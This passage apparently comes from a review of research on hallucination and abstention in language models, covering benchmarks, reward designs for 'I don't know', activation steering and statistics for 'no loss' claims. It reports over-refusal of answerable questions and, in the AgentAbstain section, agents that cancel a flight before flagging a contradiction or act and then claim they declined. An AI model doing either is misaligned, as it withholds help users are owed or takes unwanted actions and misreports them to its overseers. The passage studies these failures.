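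This happens whenever H is greater than 2(1 − A), as it is for Claude Fable 5.2, where H is 0.57 and 2(1 − A) is 0.42. The effect is small, and new knowledge normally also replaces some wrong answers, which always raises the total. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since replacing an abstention with a correct answer always raises it, and replacing an error with one raises it twice as much.

### HalluHard: long answers over several turns

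AA-Omniscience questions have answers of a few words, but people often want explanations that contain many separate claims. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such answers with 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. One describes a witness in an assault trial and asks whether the testimony is admissible. Another language model then generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user.

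The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. For the first three subjects, an automatic judge picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads the full text where it can. Even a true claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support it. In programming, the whole reply fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

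| Average hallucination rate | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | not tested |

Web search helped more with finding real sources than with reporting them accurately. On research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's share of claims with faulty references from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, but 29.5 percent of its claims still went beyond what the source supported. Error rates tended to rise in later turns, except in programming. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 4 to 20 percent of incorrect first-turn references reappeared later.

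Opus has a similar "hallucination rate" on both benchmarks, 58 percent on AA-Omniscience and 60 percent here, but the rates measure different things. The AA-Omniscience rate is calculated over the short questions Opus failed to answer correctly, while the rate here is calculated mostly over the claims it chose to make. Gemini 3 Pro is 30 points worse than Opus on AA-Omniscience but only 2 points worse here.

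HalluHard doesn't penalize a model for withholding content. The judge treats an admission of uncertainty as free of hallucination, and the program that extracts the claims skips such statements. Fan and colleagues recognize that a model could improve its hallucination rate by making fewer claims, so they sample five claims from each reply. This keeps long replies from dominating the results, but a reply with five safe claims can still score as well as one with thirty. The score also doesn't measure whether a reply answered the question fully.

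One experiment by Fan and colleagues gives a partial view of lost content. They varied the models' reasoning effort on legal questions and reported how many claims they could sample, capped at 1,500. Multiplying that number by the share of claims without hallucinations gives a rough count of supported claims.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Claims sampled | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
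| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4 | 1,267 | about 680 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7 | 1,477 | about 1,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2 | 1,184 | about 640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8 | 1,454 | about 800 |

GPT-5.2 did not lower its rate by making fewer claims. Extra effort barely changed Opus's rate, but the model made about a quarter more supported claims and about a fifth more unsupported ones. The limit of five claims per reply hides any further differences in length.

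Fan and colleagues did report abstentions in a separate test of 350 short questions. The models often declined questions about invented artworks and research papers but tended to guess about real, little-known ones. GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned first, especially on questions about the little-known works. Those questions have answers, so some of the extra abstentions could be over-refusals, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would have answered correctly.

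## Abstain-R1: training a model to decline only when it should

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts the same question several times, and a program checks and scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This suits math problems, where answers are easy to check. But if only correct answers earn a reward, training doesn't encourage the model to decline a question that has no answer.

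*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a small model on answerable and unanswerable questions, with different rewards for each. The unanswerable questions are clearly worded but have no reliable answer, because a necessary fact is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows the answer. One problem defines x and asks for x² + y without defining y.

### The reward and the training data

| Question | Reply | Reward |
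|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct | 1 |
| | Wrong | 0 |
| | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation of the problem | 1 |
| | "I don't know", without the right explanation | 0.3 |
| | Anything else | 0 |

A correctly formatted reply earns one more point in every case, so the format doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

In the example, a useful explanation would point out that y is undefined or ask for its value. During training, another small model compared each explanation with a reference. This grader was strict, accepting 61 of 174 sampled explanations for math problems, while the stronger model o4-mini accepted 153. Many good explanations would therefore have earned only 0.3.

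The base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has about 3 billion parameters. It first learned from 4,600 worked examples in several subjects, written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. The reinforcement learning stage then used SUM, a dataset of 50,000 paired math problems, with about 70 percent of the training questions answerable. The test set, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions in eight fields, drawn from the same collections as the worked examples and from a part of SUM that Liang and colleagues kept out of training.

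### Changing the penalty for abstaining

Liang and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty of 0, 0.5 or 1 point for abstaining on an answerable question. The table gives percentages of each kind of question.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
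| No penalty | 46.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

With no penalty, the model handled unanswerable questions best and answerable ones worst, and its base accuracy was lower than the untrained model's. A penalty of 1 reduced abstentions on answerable questions by about 16 points, adding 11 correct answers and 5 wrong ones per hundred questions.

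Most of this benefit came from raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5. Raising it further to 1 left accuracy almost unchanged and added 2 wrong answers per hundred. The model also abstained more often on unanswerable questions, where one would expect it to abstain less, so the differences between the 0.5 and 1 versions may be partly chance.

Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions. Abstain-R1 does beat the untrained model by 8 points, but the same model reached 67.5 percent when trained without unanswerable questions. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 abstained on 20 more answerable questions per hundred and gave 10 fewer correct answers, so about half of the extra answers it withheld would have been right. In return, it declined 68 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 4 percent for the other version.

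### Does the penalty bring back guessing?

When an answerable question is too hard for the model, "I don't know" is an honest reply, but Abstain-R1 gives it the lowest reward. A guess with probability p of being right gets p on average, while abstaining gets −1, so guessing is better even if p is zero. On the scale used earlier for SimpleQA, where a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, a wrong answer here scores 0.5. The error penalty L is therefore −0.5, which encourages guessing more than ordinary accuracy scoring, where L is 0.

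Suppose the model makes five attempts at a problem it can't solve, with four wrong answers and one "I don't know". The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1, for an average of −0.2. The wrong answers score above average, so training makes them more likely and the honest reply less likely.

The model isn't told which questions are answerable, however, and abstaining pays if the question turns out to be unanswerable. Let q be the probability that the question is answerable, w the penalty for abstaining on an answerable question, and r the average reward for abstaining on an unanswerable one. Answering earns qp on average, and abstaining earns (1 − q)r − qw. Answering is better when

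q > r / (r + p + w)

If the model always explains its abstentions correctly, r is 1. The table shows how likely it must be that a question has an answer for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Penalty w | No chance of a right answer (p = 0) | Even chance (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never pays | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |

With Abstain-R1's penalty of 1, a model that doesn't know the answer to a question still gets a higher expected reward by making one up if q, the probability that the question has an answer, is above 50 percent. The strict grader lowers this threshold. If it accepts 35 percent of explanations, as in the sample of 174, r is about 0.55 and the threshold is about 35 percent. About 70 percent of the training questions were answerable, so a model that couldn't tell which ones were would get the most reward by answering all of them.

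The results by subject show where this happened. These are some of the fields in Abstain-Test, before and after training.

| Answerable questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 46.6 → 71.2 | 48.9 → 28.4 | 4.5 → 0.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 52.5 → 54.0 | 24.0 → 17.0 | 23.5 → 29.0 |
| World knowledge | 42.5 → 37.0 | 36.0 → 24.0 | 21.5 → 39.0 |
| Fact-checking | 28.0 → 24.5 | 25.0 → 25.5 | 47.0 → 50.0 |

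The trained model failed to solve 28.8 percent of the answerable math problems, and it gave wrong answers to nearly all of those instead of abstaining. It had learned to say "I don't know" when a problem lacked information, but it almost never did so when a problem was too hard. The untrained model also rarely abstained on these problems, so training strengthened an existing tendency to answer them.

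On world knowledge questions, the model abstained far more often after training and gave fewer answers, both correct and wrong. The reinforcement learning data contained only math problems, so the penalty applied directly only to math. In other subjects, the model probably relied more on the worked examples, about half of which showed it how to decline. The overall 8-point gain in base accuracy therefore comes mainly from math and hides losses elsewhere.

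### A fixed reward for "I don't know"

The opposite approach is to reward abstention on questions that do have answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount r for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being correct, it earns 2p − 1 points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining when p is greater than (1 + r) / 2. They trained two small models on four-option questions from medical exams. The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and "I don't know" replies.

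| r | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With an abstention reward of −0.5, abstaining earns no more than a random guess among four options, and neither model abstained. With a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. It got 47 percent right and 53 percent wrong before training, so answering everything would have earned it about −0.06 per question. Qwen got 67.5 percent right before training and would have earned 0.35 per question by answering everything, so the same reward made it more cautious but did not lead it to abstain on every question.

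Before training, Qwen answered 65 percent of questions correctly and 27 percent incorrectly when it could choose "I don't know". Training with a reward of 0.3 removed 17 errors and 17 correct answers per hundred questions, which is an improvement only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. With a reward of 0, the model lost about 10 correct answers and made as many errors as before. Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

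On open-ended math problems, Granite never learned to abstain when abstaining earned a reward of −0.25. It almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no such replies to reinforce. Its accuracy still rose from 46 to 66 percent. Another version was first trained on examples in which a random 30 percent of the answers were "I don't know", then with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining. It got 35 percent right and 26 percent wrong. Jha and colleagues compare this with the untrained model, which got 54 percent wrong. But compared with the model trained only with reinforcement learning, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred problems.

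### A reward that depends on the question

A fixed reward pays the same for declining an easy question as for declining one the model can't answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, address this with AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning). They applied it to a search agent, a model that looks up information in several steps before answering, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Before this training, they measure how often a version of the agent without abstention training gets each training question right. If that share is p, abstaining on the question earns

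1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage factor" between 0 and 1. (They treat any p below 0.05 as 0.05.) With γ = 0.2, abstaining on a question that the agent gets right 20 percent of the time earns about 0.28, more than the 0.2 it can expect from answering. At a success rate of 80 percent, abstaining earns only 0.04. The two options are equal at about 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for γ = 1, so a lower γ makes the agent more willing to answer.

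The reward for abstaining also changes during training. It falls if the agent abstains more than expected from its success rates and rises if the agent abstains less.

The table gives average results on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. All these agents first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
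|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL avoided about 16 errors per hundred questions and lost only 2 correct answers, which is worthwhile at any error penalty above about 0.15. The fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same number of errors but lost 6 correct answers. The advantage is smaller for more cautious agents (last two rows).

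Without the 5,000 example searches, a fixed reward of 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9 percent of questions. Searching is hard for an untrained agent, while "I don't know" earns a small reward every time. AWA-RL avoided this collapse. At γ = 0.2, its agent answered 46 percent of questions correctly and abstained on 25 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data without a special reward for abstaining. When 30 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent that had seen the example searches abstained on 2 percent of the test questions, while the agent that had not seen them abstained on 52 percent. The mix of questions alone therefore gives little control over when a model declines.

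AWA-RL deals with the problem in Abstain-R1's reward by rewarding abstention most on questions the model usually gets wrong. But its test questions all have known answers, so the results don't show whether the agent would notice a false premise. Zhang and colleagues warn that such an agent may decline more questions about minority cultures and other subjects that models know less about.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

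Ordinary training for reasoning may make abstention worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones. The unanswerable questions have missing information, false premises, unknown or outdated answers, or answers that depend on opinion. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. A model also counts as abstaining if it corrects a false premise or asks for the missing information.

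They report that reasoning training reduced abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, by 24 percent on average. The figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78 → 81 | 66 → 46 |
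| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 75 → 80 | 71 → 43 |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 points, so the 24 percent figure is the average drop in percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the drop is about 35 percent. The reasoning versions gained 3 to 5 points in accuracy.

Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim, and other models in the same study showed much smaller effects. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had a recall of 66 percent, close to GPT-4o's 69. In the Tülu 3 series, which has a published version from each stage of training, the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lowered recall by only 1 or 2 points. The automatic judge also agreed with human labels on just 88 percent of a sample, although that error rate wouldn't explain a drop of 20 points or more.

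Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer on math and science questions raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

### Newer models

These models are from 2025 or earlier, but studies from 2026 found similar problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions had a much larger gap between their accuracy on answerable questions and their abstention on unanswerable ones. Higher accuracy on answerable questions also widens this gap, so the gap overstates the loss in abstention. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less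 on flawed instructions for robots when they used more reasoning effort.

Reasoning models often detect that a question lacks necessary information before they answer it. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the initial rate. Even when Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the missing fact in questions like this, the model still output a made-up answer more than 40% of the time.

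Li and Gu corrected much of this by training on the payphone question alone. They gave one copy of the model an instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions, then trained another copy to behave the same way without the instruction. Qwen3-4B's success on unanswerable questions rose from 47 to 86 percent, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6 to 87.1 percent. Training on a version of the payphone question that included the initial rate didn't improve the model, so the example seems to have worked because that fact was missing.

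Tsvilodub and colleagues instead used a reward that added points for correct answers and justified abstentions, and subtracted points when a model kept reasoning after detecting that information was missing. They report that abstention improved by an average of 14.7 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler penalty for long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points. Both studies trained models with at most 8 billion parameters.

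Some leading models of late 2026 abstain often but not very selectively. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct option present and once with a wrong option in its place. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63 percent of questions when the correct option was present and about 74 percent when it was missing. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a similar increase of 10.8 points, while the average increase across all eight models was 5 points. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol rarely abstained, doing so on only 0.2 percent of questions with a correct option and little more without one.

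Astra may have been unable to answer many of the questions correctly, in which case its abstentions were reasonable. But it answered only 37 percent of the questions that had a correct option, so its joint accuracy could not exceed that.

### Agents that should act or hold back

A model that can send emails or transfer money may take an irreversible action if it fails to abstain. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated work environments. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, so the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification.

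The main score is joint accuracy, as in VideoHallucer. The models correctly handled an average of 80.6 percent of the first kind of task and 59.1 percent of the second.

| Model | Should act | Should hold back | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

The top two models, Gemini and Opus, have nearly the same joint accuracy, but Gemini completes more legitimate tasks and Opus takes fewer actions that it shouldn't. Success on one task in a pair barely predicted success on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

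The test checks the agent's actions as well as its final message, because the message may not match the actions. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models canceled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6 percent of the tasks where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then said it had declined. Abstain-R1 bases its reward only on the final message, so it would reward such a reply.

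In another 17.8 percent, the agent didn't act but didn't say why, so the user wouldn't know what to fix. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure. Some problems could be discovered only while the agent was working, for example when two records disagreed. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the tool result that revealed the problem and continued anyway.

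## CASAL: changing a model's internals and checking its other skills

Abstain-R1 and similar methods train a model by rewarding its replies, which changes its internals indirectly. Activation steering directly changes the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a question. If questions the model can't answer produce different activations, on average, from questions it can, subtracting the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones gives a direction called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs can make it more likely to abstain.

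*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works, with an emphasis on steering. Of these, 48 change a model's internal states, including 29 from 2026. Huang warns that a direction in those states that predicts whether a statement is true is only a candidate for steering, because changing it may not change the answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a common steering method reduced hallucinations but made the model worse at questions it could previously answer.

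### How CASAL trains steering into a model

Yang and colleagues' own method, CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), trains the effect of steering into the model's weights, so nothing has to be added when the model runs. It has three steps:

1. The model answers each training question ten times. If at least seven answers are right, the question counts as known. If at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown. The method drops the rest.
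2. At one chosen layer, the method records the activations at the last word or word fragment of each question and averages them for each group. It then sets a target for every question. For an unknown question, the target is the original activation plus α × (unknown average − known average). For a known question, it is the original plus α × (known average − unknown average).
3. Training adjusts weights in that layer until its activations are close to the targets. The new weights then replace the old ones.

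If the two averages start a distance d apart, the averages of the targets are (1 + 2α)d apart. With α = 1, the gap triples, which makes it easier for later layers to treat the two groups differently. The training never scores a written answer. It also needs little data. With 640 examples, it reduced hallucinations at least as much as standard fine-tuning methods did with 12,800.

### Known and unknown questions

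Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model attempts and gets wrong. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, CASAL cut this rate from 74 to 23 percent for questions not used in training. They also trained the model on TriviaQA questions based on Wikipedia and tested it on TriviaQA questions based on other web pages, where the rate fell from 51 to 32 percent.

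The main comparison gives these percentages for known questions:

| Known questions | Refused, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.93 → 7.29 | 95.82 → 95.34 |
| EntityQA | 8.94 → 6.84 | 88.59 → 89.90 |
| PopQA | 18.19 → 19.89 | 91.08 → 85.11 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that CASAL does not cause over-refusal or lower performance on known questions. The results on TriviaQA and EntityQA are consistent with this, but accuracy on PopQA fell by 6 points.

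The refusal and accuracy figures often add up to more than 100 percent, so the accuracy probably covers only the questions the model answered. If so, the model correctly answered about 75 percent of all known PopQA questions before training ((1 − 0.1819) × 91.08) and 68 percent afterward. On TriviaQA's web questions, refusals rose from 7.9 to 11.7 percent and accuracy fell from 95.8 to 90.1 percent. By the same calculation, correct answers fell from 88 to 80 percent of known questions.

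The calculation can also favor the method in cases where the refusal rate alone would suggest serious over-refusal. On questions about pictures of food, CASAL raised a vision-language model's refusals of known questions from 14 to 25 percent, but accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 77 to 90 percent. The share of known questions answered correctly therefore stayed at about 66 or 67 percent.

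To look for damage to other skills, Yang and colleagues ran four general tests.

| Test | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 68.01 | 68.04 |
| GSM8K | School math problems | 77.48 | 77.02 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 33.31 | 33.18 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations, scored out of 10 | 7.38 | 7.57 |

All four scores barely changed. CASAL seems to have left these skills largely intact, although the tests can't rule out small losses. Yang and colleagues have not systematically tested CASAL on reasoning models or long answers.

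### MPD and its two percentages

MPD, introduced by Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, edits a model's weights without training it. It starts with two descriptions of each image, one faithful and one containing invented details. It finds the main patterns in the activations for the faithful descriptions and removes them from the activations for the others. What remains should be specific to hallucination, whereas simply subtracting one set of activations from the other could also remove meaning that the descriptions share. In each edited layer, MPD selects the 6,000 weight vectors most closely aligned with this remainder and removes the remainder's directions from them.

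The study reports 23.4 percent fewer hallucinations with 97.4 percent of general ability kept, but doesn't explain what the 23.4 percent is a share of. Its main results use CHAIR, which checks captions for objects that aren't in the picture. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with such an object fell from 20.4 to 12.8 percent, a relative drop of 37 percent. Across three models and two versions of CHAIR, the relative drops range from 37 to 42 percent.

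The source of the 97.4 percent is also unclear. The study attributes it to LLaVA-Bench and MME, but LLaVA-Bench scores rose, so they can't account for a loss. The figure matches LLaVA-1.5's BLEU score, which fell from 15.72 to 15.31, or 97.4 percent of its original value. BLEU measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. If that is the source, the figure describes one model's caption wording and not general ability.

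A model can also lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, so a caption test needs to measure what the model leaves out. AMBER, another image benchmark, measures the share of the objects in a picture that the caption mentions. With MPD, that share stayed about the same for two models and fell from 65.2 to 63.2 percent for MiniGPT-4, so MPD didn't work mainly by shortening the list of objects. The gains were uneven, with MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate on AMBER falling from 69.2 to 45.7 percent and LLaVA-1.5's only from 26.4 to 25.1 percent.

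However, editing lowered LLaVA-1.5's average score from 2.26 to 1.57 on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to open questions about images from 0 to 6. The title's "without performance degradation" is therefore too strong. Zhu and colleagues describe 1.57 as the highest score for that model, although the unedited version did better.

### A circuit study with a hidden shift toward "no"

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the components of a model that contribute to hallucination. They used the hardest version of POPE, the yes/no test of objects in images. For each question, they ran the model normally, then again with noise added to the image data. In further noisy runs, they restored one component at a time to its normal state and measured how far the model moved back toward the correct answer. They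 assigned a component to the "hallucination pathway" if restoring it had a larger effect on questions where the model had hallucinated than on questions it had answered correctly.

Next, they reduced the output of these components to a quarter or a half. For LLaVA-1.6, they reduced only the ten strongest, because reducing all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points. In the main result, hallucination, measured as the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes", fell by 40 to 76 percent, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. The drops in hallucination are relative, so LLaVA-1.6's 40 percent is a fall from 5 to 3 percent.

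Overall accuracy does not show how well a model recognizes objects that are present. If half the questions concern present objects, as is usual in POPE, overall accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on present and absent objects. After the change, Llama-3.2-Vision had an overall accuracy of 84.6 percent and correctly rejected 95.6 percent of absent objects, so it must have recognized 2 × 84.6 − 95.6 = 73.6 percent of present ones. The third column below gives the result of this calculation for all five models.

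| Before → after | "Yes" to absent objects | "Yes" to present objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 88 → 74 | 84.8 → 84.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 92 → 78 | 88.4 → 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 85 → 78 | 88.2 → 87.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 92 → 85 | 88.0 → 87.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 82 → 80 | 88.5 → 88.5 |

Llama-3.2-Vision gave 14 fewer false "yes" answers per hundred absent objects, but also 14 fewer correct ones per hundred present objects. The models mostly said "no" more often. None became more accurate, so there is no sign that any got better at telling present objects from absent ones.

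The choice of components still mattered. Reducing the same number of randomly chosen components didn't lower hallucination, and switching off the components that support correct answers lowered accuracy to chance. Liu and colleagues present the experiment as a test of what these components do, not as a method ready for use.

Liu and colleagues also tried the same settings on AMBER's yes/no questions. False "yes" answers about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47 percent in three models. For attributes such as color, only two models improved noticeably, by 17 and 23 percent. They think errors about attributes may partly depend on other components. But the correct answer to every AMBER question they used is "no", so these results can't show whether the models also rejected more true statements.

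### Different tests, different winners

Xiao and colleagues compared several methods on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, by collecting results on four tests. Most of the methods change the model through training. HALVA, for example, trains it on pairs of correct and hallucinated responses.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, accuracy | POPE, accuracy | HaloQuest, score | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
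| Unchanged | 74.7 | 85.9 | 22.6 | 54.0 |
| HALVA | 83.4 | 84.8 | 23.9 | 54.0 |
| HA-DPO | 78.1 | 86.9 | not given | 60.0 |
| REVERSE | 74.2 | 85.9 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| FINER-Tuning | 82.3 | 86.7 | 38.8 | 49.0 |

Each of the four methods is the best on one test, so a study that reported only that test could make any of them look like the best overall. HALVA gained almost 9 points on AMBER but lost 1 on POPE, although both tests ask yes/no questions about images. HA-DPO has the highest POPE score but hallucinates more than the unchanged model on MMHal-Bench, where it has to write its own answers. REVERSE nearly halved hallucinations on MMHal-Bench but didn't improve on either yes/no test. FINER-Tuning, Xiao and colleagues' own method, is the only one that improved on all four tests. The methods used different training data, so the table can't show which technique is best in itself.

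*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in text models. It sorts 9,448 test items by whether they target incorrect knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning or failure to follow instructions. The last category includes replies that break a length limit, which aren't hallucinations in the sense used here. The paper compares three common remedies: changing the number of examples in the prompt, using a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, and fine-tuning on reasoning problems. None gave stable improvements across all four categories. Wu and colleagues conclude that mitigation often improves one kind of task while worsening another.

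### What a claim of "no loss" requires

A study can show that any loss is probably smaller than some limit if researchers set that limit before seeing the results, though no test can prove that a change had exactly zero effect. A limit of 2 points may be acceptable for a trivia assistant but too high for a medical one.

The test then needs enough questions. If a model has accuracy p on n questions, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having only a sample of possible questions, is

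√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80 percent accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319), or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The difference between two separate results has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so its interval extends roughly 3 points in each direction.

CASAL's score on GSM8K fell by 0.46 points, or about six questions. Treating the two scores as separate results gives an interval from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 3.7, which doesn't rule out a loss of 2 or even 3 points.

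But both versions of the model answered the same questions. Most of the uncertainty comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and much of it cancels out when each question is compared with itself. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions whose result changed. Yang and colleagues don't give these counts, so the numbers here are invented to match their totals:

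| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 986 | 36 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 267 |

Let b be the number of questions the model newly gets wrong, here 36, and c the number it newly gets right, here 30. If the change had no overall effect, b and c should be about equal. The test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as significant at the 5 percent level. Here it is 36/66, or about 0.5, so the difference could easily be chance.

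A nonsignificant result doesn't establish that there was no loss. If a model newly fails 8 questions out of 100 and newly solves 2, the value is 3.6, which is not significant, yet the measured loss is 6 points. A claim of no loss therefore needs the confidence interval as well. The loss is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of approximately

√(b + c) / n

For the invented GSM8K counts, that is 0.6 points, and the interval runs from a gain of 0.8 to a loss of 1.7. This would support a claim that the loss is below 2 points, which the two separate scores could not. With 156 new errors and 150 new successes, the net loss would still be six questions, but the interval would extend to a loss of 3.1 points. The strength of the evidence from the same change in score therefore depends on how many answers changed. Readers can check this only if a study publishes its results question by question, or at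 least b and c.

A study needs many more questions as its limit on accuracy loss gets stricter. Suppose a method does no harm overall but changes the result on 5 percent of questions. A study then needs about 3,900 questions, three times as many as GSM8K has, for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 1-point loss. The circuit study was right to set a limit, 2 accuracy points, when choosing its settings, but it checked this on only 100 questions.

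### General benchmarks and matched questions

Even a very large test can't detect a loss in a skill it doesn't cover. CASAL's scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed, while its accuracy on known PopQA questions fell by 6 points. MMLU is multiple-choice and GSM8K tests arithmetic and reasoning, so neither closely resembles the short factual questions that CASAL trains a model to answer or refuse. To detect over-refusal on such questions, a study needs answerable questions that match the unanswerable ones in subject and form.

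Testing only on matched questions can miss other damage. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B to imitate correct answers to questions about images. When they trained it on only false questions, its accuracy on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, fell from 91.5 to 69.1 percent. Adding true questions to the training raised accuracy to 92.2 percent, but that model still scored lower than the original on MMStar, a general test of image understanding (63.3 versus 68.0 percent).

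An average over general tests can also hide a loss on one of them. RLAIF-V, which trains a model on another model's judgments of its answers, lowered OmniLMM-12B's average on six such tests only from 46.3 to 45.7, but the score on one of them, NaturalBench, fell from 26.9 to 19.4.

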